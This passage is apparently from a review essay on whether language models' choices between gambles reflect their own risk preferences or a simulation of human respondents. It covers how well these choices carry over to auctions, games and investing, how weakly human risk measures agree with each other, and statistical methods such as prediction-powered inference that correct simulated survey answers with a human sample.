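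All of this evidence consists of choices between two described options. None of the models managed a portfolio over time or played poker. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that lottery answers may not predict what models do as agents. They leave for future work the question of whether a model's risk profile predicts behavior such as breaking safety rules for a better result.

Feng and colleagues provide an indirect comparison from auctions. A seller who sets a high reserve price, the lowest bid she will accept, earns more if the item sells but risks not selling it. Models given no instruction about risk set prices close to those they set when told to be risk averse, and lower than those they set when told to seek risk. That looks like a cautious default, but only lottery answers from the same models could show whether models that are more cautious in lotteries are also more cautious in auctions.

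*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* compares tasks more directly, by ranking six models from most to least cautious in each of three kinds of task and checking whether the rankings agree. Ranking is sensible, because a model could be bolder in one task than in another and still be the boldest of the group in both. With so few models, however, only near-perfect agreement between two tasks would be convincing. Two random rankings of six models put at least 13 of the 15 pairs in the same order about 3% of the time.

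### Outcomes that models choose but don't work for

Two studies have tested transfer more thoroughly for preferences other than risk. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, began much as Mazeika and colleagues did in *Utility Engineering*. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, either political policies or numbers of people or animals saved. They fitted a utility ranking to part of each model's choices, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices.

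The same models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three AI judges, who didn't know which outcome each entry was written for, decided which entry was better. If a model tries harder for outcomes it prefers, its entries for those outcomes should have been better.

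| Entry | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Prompt with an appeal to do well | Same prompt without the appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Sponsor funds something harmful | No sponsor or cause | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges detected the difference. Outcomes far apart in the ranking affected essay quality no more than close ones, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better essays than a prompt with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing didn't help either.

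Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence of something that motivates a model elsewhere. This is a serious problem for reading a fitted utility function as a list of what a model wants, but less of a problem for the claim that lottery answers reveal an attitude to risk, because preferring an outcome doesn't have to mean working harder for it. A professional translator with a favorite charity, for example, may translate equally well for any charity. A risk preference is a tendency to choose in a certain way, so a test of whether it carries over should give the model another choice. Zhou and Ackerman also describe work by Slama and co-authors in which models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

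### Generous in questionnaires and selfish in games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared three open-weight models' choices in preference tests with their choices in games. The 15 tests, ten from research on people and five new, were used to measure the weight the models' choices gave to their own money, another player's money, inequality and the environment. The models also played three games with a scripted partner whose rule was stated in the prompt. In the first game, contributing to a common fund cost the contributor money but raised total earnings. In the second, both players risked losing money if their combined contributions were too small. In the third, they drew on a shared resource that could collapse.

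The researchers described preferences in both settings with one formula. Leaving out a constant that only sets the scale, it is

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

X is the player's own money, Y is the partner's money, and E is the environmental outcome. The weights on money, inequality and the environment are m, q and e, and a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner.

When the prompt assigned no persona, a was about 0.5 in the choice tests for all three models and close to 0 in every game. Suppose that each token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to her and 0.8 to her partner, so she loses 0.6 and he gains 0.8. At a = 0.5, the two changes average to a gain of 0.1, so she should contribute all she has. At a = 0, only her loss counts, so she should contribute nothing. Someone who relied on the choice tests would therefore wrongly expect the models to play generously.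 The gap remained in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation.

Choices in one game predicted choices in another better. Abels and colleagues estimated the preferences together with habits that can disguise them, such as looking only one round ahead, repeating the last move or occasionally choosing at random. They then used the estimates from one game, without adjustment, to predict choices in another. These predictions were generally at least as accurate as those of a benchmark that used the preferences the researchers had assigned and assumed perfect play.

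But the models in this comparison had assigned characters. The researchers had written 24 profiles, such as a player who cares only about her own money, and a model kept the same profile in every game, so a successful prediction shows that it played the character consistently. The runs without a persona are better evidence of a default, since the models' choices gave almost no weight to the partner's money in any of the three games. A model that treats its own tokens as the score to maximize would make the same choices, though.

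The study also can't show whether an attitude to risk carries over, because its formula has no parameter for one. One of the games includes a chance of losing money, and a risk-averse player who contributes to prevent that loss could look like someone who cares about her partner or the environment.

### How poorly people's risk tasks agree

People mostly fail this kind of test too, so it doesn't show that people have real risk preferences and models don't. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin complete 39 measures of risk-taking in a day. The measures were attitude questionnaires, questions about how often people smoke, gamble or take other real risks, and behavioral tasks, nearly all done for money.

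| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Attitude questionnaires with each other | 0.20 |
| Real risky activities with each other | 0.18 |
| Attitude questionnaires with real risky activities | 0.13 |
| Behavioral tasks with each other | 0.08 |
| Behavioral tasks with attitude questionnaires | 0.06 |
| Behavioral tasks with real risky activities | 0.03 |

At a correlation of 0.08, one task accounts for less than 1% of the differences between people on another. The correlation is low partly because the measures are noisy. When 109 participants repeated them six months later, their two results correlated at an average of 0.46 on the tasks and 0.68 on the attitude questionnaires. Psychologists correct for noise by dividing the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For two tasks with the average reliability of 0.46, this gives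 0.08/0.46, or about 0.17, which is still weak.

Frey and colleagues found a general factor of risk preference that was stable over six months, with a correlation of 0.85. It covered both what people say about themselves and activities such as smoking. But it explained almost nothing about people's choices in the behavioral tasks, the kind of measure researchers most often borrow for language models.

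Holt and Laury's list does no better than the rest. *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) compared six tasks with real payoffs, again with 1,507 participants. Choices on the list correlated at 0.34 with choices on another set of price lists, 0.08 with pumps in the balloon game and 0.06 with the number of cards turned over. Estimates from prospect theory were also inconsistent across tasks. The median loss-aversion parameter, lambda, was 1.64 in the price lists and 0.43 in the card game, so the typical participant was loss averse in the price lists and gain seeking in the card game.

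Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in a later and much larger analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which pooled 358 measures from 579,114 respondents. The average correlation between measures was 0.17, and it was around 0.1 or lower between measures of different kinds. Differences in the measures' reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in these correlations, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason the correlations are low.

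Unlike people, many recent models answer the same gamble almost identically every time, so noise can't explain why their results differ between tasks. There are also far fewer models than people to test. With twelve models, as in Buchanan and Foster's study, a correlation between two tasks must exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A study of that size would almost certainly miss a relationship as weak as the one found in people.

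Asking models to describe themselves probably doesn't solve the problem. Frey and colleagues suggest that people's self-reports are consistent because people recall episodes from their own lives. A model usually has no record of its earlier conversations. In Liu, Yang and Tam's experiment, Llama 3 8B's descriptions of its characters didn't match the gambles it chose for them.

### What a failure or a success would mean

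Most people's attitudes to risk also differ between tasks, so disagreement between tasks doesn't rule out risk preferences in a model. A model that is cautious with lotteries and bold with cards has no general preference for safety, but it could still have a stable attitude to each. The disagreement would matter more to someone who wants to predict an agent's behavior, because she would have to test the agent on the kind of decision she plans to delegate.

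If a model faithfully simulates survey participants, its lottery choices should also fail to predict its behavior in other tasks. By the standard of expected value, all of Pedroni and colleagues' participants were too cautious in the balloon game, while 79% took too much risk in the card game. A model that simulates such participants should show the same pattern. A model with a general disposition toward risk should err in the same direction in both games, and one that calculates its answers should stay close to expected value in both, as far as it can guess when the balloons will burst. This test needs only one model, whereas correlating choices across tasks needs dozens. Because both games are well known, the researcher would have to change the story and the payoffs, and run the new versions with people first.

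A model might instead be equally cautious with lotteries, balloons, cards and a real budget. Its own disposition would explain this, but so would a single cautious character that it simulates throughout, as the assigned profiles in Abels and colleagues' games illustrate. Consistency between lottery choices and another task is stronger evidence of the model's own disposition when the other task is less like a survey. For example, a coding agent's record of commands and error messages contains no experimenter and no participant to imitate. If lottery answers predicted whether the agent would try a quick but unreliable fix when failure would use up its budget, it would be hard to argue that those answers were only forecasts of what a survey participant would say.

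The caution could still be a trait of the Assistant character that Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe. A researcher can test whether caution comes from an assigned persona by deleting the persona's description and seeing whether the caution disappears. This test doesn't work for the Assistant, because the Assistant is the character that remains when the prompt describes nobody else.

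## What each view implies for reading results and for behavioral economics

### Seventy safe choices out of 100

Suppose a study offers a language model a sure $10 or a 50% chance of $24 and reports that it chose the safe option in 70 of 100 runs. On the own-disposition view, a single chooser faced the same decision 100 times and was close to indifferent. On the simulated-respondent view, the model predicts that about 70% of people would take the $10, and each run samples from that prediction.

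Both interpretations depend on the temperature setting, since scores that give 70 safe choices out of 100 at temperature 1 would give about 84 at temperature 0.5. A researcher measuring the strength of the model's preference can report the gap between the scores, here ln(70/30), or about 0.85. A researcher forecasting human choices should use temperature 1, because training on human text optimizes the probabilities at that setting.

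The standard 95% interval for this result is

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100)

or 61% to 79%. If the model is a single chooser, the interval describes how often it would take the $10 in response to this exact prompt. Raising the number of runs to 10,000 would narrow it to about one point either side, and with an open-weight model the researcher can read the probability directly. Neither tells her what would happen if she reworded the question, so she learns more from new wordings than from extra runs.

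If the answers are a forecast of people, extra runs can make the interval miss the true value. Suppose that 60% of people would take the $10. The interval from 10,000 runs would be very narrow and centered ten points too high. With 80 runs, the margin is ten points, so the interval just reaches the true value. For this question, the simulated sample is therefore worth at most about 80 people, however many times the researcher runs it. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) develops a way to choose the number of simulated answers so that the interval contains the human value about as often as it should. With this method, a wide interval is a sign that the model and the population differ a lot.

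*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) uses a related measure, the number of human observations a standard statistical method would need to predict people as well as the model does. A random forest would need at least 590 observations to match the model at predicting who owns a home. For another outcome, the lower bound was only 17. A model's success on one question therefore doesn't show how useful it will be on another.

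The right human comparison also differs between the views. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked Americans to choose between pairs of life stories and showed some of them the same pair again four weeks later. People repeated their choice 74% of the time, while two different people agreed 61% of the time. A researcher who treats the model as one chooser should compare its consistency with a repeat rate like the 74%. If a model takes the $10 in 70% of runs, two runs agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so it would be less consistent than those people were. On the simulated-respondent view, this comparison is irrelevant, and the researcher should instead compare the 70% with the share of a large sample who take the $10 when each person answers once.

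On the own-disposition view, a new version of a model is a different chooser, so the old result remains true of the old version but has to be measured again for the new one. On the simulated-respondent view, both versions estimate the same quantity, which is how people choose. Releasing a new version doesn't change that quantity, so if one version gives 70% and the next gives 50%, at least one of them is wrong, and human data can show which.

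Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, are wary of making a model's output the object of study. They ask whether economists would then have to revisit every paper that used GPT-5 once OpenAI released GPT-6, and they argue that the economically interesting quantity is something other than the output. This is a good objection to a paper about people, but a bank that lets a model trade needs to know about the model's output, so it needs to test each new version.

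### Three claims that need different evidence

A paper's conclusion that a model "shows human-like risk aversion and will invest too cautiously" would combine claims about the model, about people, and about what the model will do with a client's money.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model prefers safe options | Cautious choices across wordings, option orders and kinds of gamble, with no persona in the prompt | Many runs of one prompt |
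| People prefer safe options | Answers from a sample of people to the same questions | Answers from a model that matched people in earlier studies |
| The model will invest a client's money cautiously | Its decisions in that job, with the client's instructions and the tools it will use | Lottery answers, whether or not they match people's |

Each claim can be true without the others. A model that takes the sure $10 far more often than people do may be risk averse and still predict people's choices poorly. GPT-5.6 was close to risk neutral in plain gambles but strongly risk averse when Mikaelson and colleagues put it in charge of a pension fund, so its lottery choices would not have predicted how it invested.

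Researchers most often go beyond their evidence when they make claims about people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a common approach in which researchers check a model against some known human results and then trust it on related questions that nobody has asked people. A review of 53 studies comparing models with human participants found only one that had tested the model on new scenarios that also had human answers. In the other 52, it is hard to rule out that the match came from the training data.

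A model with a small average error can still give a wrong estimate of the difference between groups. Suppose it overstates women's caution by 5 percentage points and understates men's by 5. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the average would be exactly right, but the estimated difference between women and men would be off by 10 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels were 90% accurate, yet the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time because the errors were related to the characteristics under study. Some models strongly associate women with caution, so a researcher who studies gender and risk should expect the same problem.

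### Simulation as a kind of theory

Horton and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty because they don't treat simulated answers as data about people. They compare a simulation to a toy model in economics, which is deliberately simple and serves as an aid to thinking rather than a measurement. A researcher can vary the stakes, the wording and the characters in minutes and at trivial cost, see which changes affect the answers, and test the most interesting ones with real participants.

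In one of their experiments, a model acts as an employer hiring a dishwasher. The applicants differ in experience and in the wage they ask for, and a minimum wage then forces the cheapest ones to ask for more. On average across the models, the minimum wage led the simulated employer to hire more experienced applicants at higher wages, as employers did in an earlier field experiment. Another experiment tests whether models favor whichever budget the prompt presents as the status quo. Some favored it strongly and others hardly at all. An economist planning a study could use the first result to choose what to measure, but the second shows that the answer depends on the model.

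On this approach, it matters less whose preference a simulated choice expresses, because the researcher doesn't rely on the choice as evidence. But the analogy with theory is imperfect. A reader can trace a mathematical model's result to the assumption that produced it, whereas with a language model she can only change the prompt and see what happens. She can't tell whether an effect comes from an economic mechanism or from descriptions of similar experiments in the training data.

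Simulated pilots also produce many false positives. Hullman and colleagues discuss work by Cui and co-authors, who ran 156 published experiments on language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. At those rates, if 10 of a researcher's 100 hypotheses were true, about 8 true ones and 75 false ones would pass the simulated test. Only about 10% of the hypotheses that passed would be true, the same share as before the test.

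This calculation is pessimistic because the two rates are upper limits that may belong to different models, and because an effect that wasn't significant in people may still exist. A researcher can also select the largest simulated effects instead of every significant one. Manning and co-authors compared models with people on 12 effects in four social situations, and the models got the direction right for 10. The two they got wrong were among the smaller effects, which suggests that simulation is best at finding large ones. Hullman and colleagues propose that laboratories report their simulated pilots' predictions alongside the human results, so that others can learn how useful such pilots are.

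Models also tend to overestimate effects, so a researcher who uses them to plan the size of a study may recruit too few people. Suppose that rewording a gamble raises the share of people who choose the safe option from 55% to 65%, but the simulation predicts a rise to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the predicted rise, she would recruit about 85 people for each wording. With that sample, she would have only about a 27% chance of detecting the real rise. An 80% chance would require about 370 people per wording.

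The choice of model matters even for a pilot study with gambles. A reasoning model that calculates expected value would switch after the fourth row of Holt and Laury's list every time. The list is meant to measure differences between people, but a researcher who took the model's choices as a forecast of human choices would conclude that it produces none.

### Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

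Some researchers want to use simulated answers in the estimate itself. Ludwig and colleagues treat a simulated answer as a cheap substitute for asking a person. They would allow it into an estimate without correction only if the model reproduces the human answers without error, including in new experiments that it can't have seen in training. One of their examples is violations of standard choice theory, such as those that Kahneman and Tversky found with their gambles. They consider the condition hard to defend for current models.

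Their alternative is a *validation sample*, a smaller set of cases for which the researcher has both the model's answer and a human answer. Ludwig and colleagues tested this on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained people had already sorted by topic. Four OpenAI models labeled samples of 5,000 bills. When they used the models' labels directly to study how a bill's topic relates to its sponsor, most of the estimates were substantially biased. Correcting the estimates with human labels for 250 of the bills reliably removed the bias, and as few as 125 gave similar results.

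*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual method for such corrections. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a country's adults would take a sure $10 over a 50% chance of $24. She draws 1,000 people at random from a population register, describes each one to a model, and has the model choose for them. The model takes the $10 for 62% of them. She also recruits 200 people from the same population to make the choice themselves, and 55% take the $10. The model had predicted 61% for these 200 from their descriptions.

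The corrected estimate is the average prediction for the large sample minus the average error in the small one:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃_j) − (1/n) Σ [f(X_i) − Y_i]

Here f is the model's prediction from a description, with 1 for the safe option and 0 for the gamble. X̃_j describes one of the N = 1,000 simulated people, X_i describes one of the n = 200 real people, and Y_i is what that person chose. The result is

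62% − (61% − 55%) = 56%

The same sum can be reordered as 55% + (62% − 61%). The estimate starts from the real people's 55%. The model's general level of caution cancels out in the subtraction, so the model adds only one percentage point, for its prediction that the 1,000 are slightly more cautious than the 200.

For this reason, the correction is sound whichever view of lottery choices is right, and the researcher doesn't need to know why the model chose as it did. If the model ignores the descriptions and always takes the $10 because it dislikes risk, both of its averages are 100% and the estimate is 55%, the same as without a model. If it calculates expected value and always gambles, both averages are 0% and the estimate is again 55%. If it simulates people well, its averages can show that the 200 volunteers happen to be a little bolder than the population, and the correction adjusts for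 that.

The method requires that the real and simulated people come from the same population and that the predictions be independent of the 200 answers. She can't train the model on those answers or keep rewording her prompt until the predictions fit them. If she meets these conditions, inaccurate predictions make the estimate less precise but leave it valid, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. The correction applies only to the quantity she calculates it for, so to report a difference between women and men, she has to correct each group separately.

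### How much precision the simulated answers add

The 95% margin around the corrected estimate is

±1.96 × √(σ²_(f−Y)/n + σ²_f/N)

where σ²_(f−Y) is the variance of the model's errors and σ²_f is the variance of its predictions. The 200 people alone would give a margin of 6.9 points. If the model predicted 90% of individuals correctly, the margin would fall to 5.3 points. At 80% correct it would be 6.8, which is hardly an improvement, and at 70% it would be 8.1, so the researcher would have done better to ignore the model.

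*PPI++* (2023) fixes this problem by giving the model's contribution a weight λ that depends on how accurate it is (this λ has nothing to do with loss aversion):

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ × (average prediction for the 1,000 − average prediction for the 200)

Ȳ is the 55% observed among real people. A λ of 1 gives the original 56%, and a λ of 0 ignores the model. At 80% accuracy, the best λ is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 55.5% with a margin of error of 5.8 points. That is as precise as a survey of about 284 people.

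Actual gains have been smaller. Hullman and colleagues report a study by Broska and co-authors that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. Together, they were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. Another group added simulated answers to two large social surveys and gained up to 14%.

Adding simulated answers should bring only modest gains. However many the researcher adds, they can multiply the effective sample size by no more than 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the model's predictions and individual people's answers. In the life-story study, GPT-5.4's choices had a correlation of up to 0.36 with those of individual respondents. With a correlation of 0.36, even an unlimited number of simulated answers would increase the effective sample size by only about 15%.

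For a single lottery question, the gain could be smaller still. Everyone faces the same gamble, so the model can predict differences between people only from their descriptions. Binz and colleagues found that descriptions barely improved predictions about individuals, although their models had also seen each participant's earlier answers. Base models and Centaur, the model fine-tuned on human choices, predict people better than ordinary assistants do, so they may be better suited to this use. Simulated answers should help more in a study with many different gambles, because the model can then also predict how people's choices vary from one gamble to another.

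Hullman and colleagues also point out that a researcher needs enough human answers to estimate the model's errors reliably, and those answers may be enough to address her original question without the model. The correction is most useful when each human answer is expensive and a little extra precision is valuable.

### Whether models can reveal human trade-offs

In the life-story study, Abdel Haq and colleagues make a more ambitious case for simulated answers. They propose a *revelation conjecture*, which says that when a researcher prompts a model to act as a member of some population, its choices carry information about that population's preferences. The weakest version requires only that the model's choices be statistically related to people's, while the strongest requires that they imply the same trade-offs, such as how much income a year of life is worth. The model doesn't have to understand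 or share the preferences.

The researchers started from 28 short biographies and randomly varied details such as the person's income and age at death. A broadly representative sample of 2,907 Americans made almost 30,000 choices between pairs of these lives. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before the researchers published their human results, so it can't have memorized them. This matters because published findings about people's biases can influence what models say.

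GPT-5.4's choices predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The correlation was 0.33 when the model answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first, compared with 0.22 between two people. One reason is that people's choices are noisy; the researchers estimate that their respondents behaved as if answering at random 30% of the time, compared with 9% or less for the model. After allowing for noise and differences between people, they estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs.

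Matching people's trade-offs is a harder test. The study estimates that GPT-5.4, when it answered directly, valued extra years of life, measured in income, about 45% more highly than people did. When it reasoned first, it valued them about 127% more highly. The 45% difference could be due to chance, but the 127% difference was too large for that. Only one other detail, hardship at work, allowed a precise comparison, and the model was again closer to people when it answered directly. Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting which life people would choose but worse at matching how they weigh one part of a life against another.

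The study deliberately left out probabilities, so it doesn't show that models can reveal attitudes to risk. There is reason to expect less success with gambles, because a model can calculate the expected value of a 50% chance of $24, and many recent models answer accordingly. No calculation gives the value of an extra year of life, so a model has to draw on something else, most obviously human writing. To extend the conjecture to risk, researchers could describe risky decisions without numbers, as Marantz and Plonsky did with their lotteries, and collect the human answers before anyone publishes them.

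Adding information about the respondents didn't noticeably improve GPT-5.4's predictions, even when it included their answers to questions about risk, money and work. The study therefore succeeded only in predicting what Americans typically prefer. An economist who wants to know how preferences differ between people would still have to ask them.

### Decisions for a client

When a model decides on someone's behalf, we need to know what it will do. Its forecast of people's choices matters only if it acts on that forecast. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra compare the client's instructions to an employment contract. Neither can cover every situation, so the model, like an employee, has to use judgment in situations they don't cover.

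Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated the sale of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so an agreement divided $4,000 between them. Each participant wrote one set for a buyer and one for a seller, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a bonus that depended on how much of the money their agents won.

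The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Participants' measured characteristics, such as demographics and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, and the text of their instructions explained 63%. Switching to better models made little difference, which suggests that the choice of model doesn't always determine what a client gets.

But the experiment gave every participant the same goal, to win as much money as possible, so that differences in taste, including attitudes to risk, would not affect the results. The participants also wrote detailed strategies. A client who asks a model to "invest my savings sensibly" leaves much more for the model to decide, and the experiment doesn't test how much the model's default matters in that case.

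The choice of model can matter in other negotiations. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded goods on behalf of the company's employees without consulting them during the bargaining. Some runs mixed agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 with agents based on the weaker Haiku. According to Practical Ecommerce, Opus agents earned $2.68 more per sale and paid $2.45 less per purchase, in a market where the median price was about $12. The difference more likely reflects bargaining skill than attitude to risk. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) separates the effects of the client, the prompt, and the company that provides the model, which such studies can confuse.

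When instructions don't specify how much risk to take, a model's default matters even if it began as imitation of human respondents. Suppose a client asks a model to invest $100,000 for 30 years and doesn't mention risk. One portfolio returns 4% a year on average, and another returns 6% with much larger swings. If each earned its average return every year, she would end up with about $324,000 from the first and $574,000 from the second. If the model picks the first because it learned to answer like a cautious survey participant, she gives up just as much expected money as if the caution were the model's own preference.

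Knowing where a model's default attitude to risk comes from still helps to predict when it will change. A model that imitates people might invest more boldly, without being asked, after a client mentions that she is a 25-year-old entrepreneur. Its caution may also come from people's answers to questions about small, hypothetical sums, which are a poor guide to investing retirement savings. A model with a stable disposition would treat the entrepreneur and a retired teacher alike unless their instructions differed. Clients of the same company would then get the same attitude to risk, but clients of another company might get a different one because default risk aversion varies between laboratories.

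The client can protect herself in either case by stating how much risk she wants. *Same Person, Different Advice* showed with its households that models respond to such statements. She should describe her tolerance in terms of the actual decision, for example by giving the largest fall in savings she could bear. A coefficient from a lottery test would be less useful, because people's lottery choices poorly predict the risks they take elsewhere.

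### What a study should report

Readers can work out which of these claims a lottery study supports if it reports five things:

- The exact wording of the prompt, including any background instructions, and the results for at least one other wording.
- Whom the prompt asks to choose: the model itself, a described person, a typical participant, or an adviser acting for a client.
- The version of the model, with its temperature and whether it reasoned before answering. Abdel Haq and colleagues used a dated copy of GPT-5.4 from March 5, 2026, because a company can change an undated model between one query and the next without telling anyone.
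- The order of the options, with separate results for each order. In the life-story study, people tended to favor the story they saw first. GPT-5.4 favored the second, about five times as strongly, when it answered directly, and the first when it reasoned.
- The human data used for comparison: who the participants were, whether they played for real money, and whether the results were public before the model's training ended.

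If a model takes a sure $10 over a gamble in 70 of 100 runs, the meaning of that result could depend on how the choices split between the two orders of the options. A model that took the $10 in 35 of 50 runs in each order may be close to indifferent, or it may be forecasting that 70% of people would take the money. Neither interpretation fits a model that took the $10 in all 50 runs when it was listed first and in 20 of 50 when it was listed second, because changing the order switched its majority choice from the $10 to the gamble.
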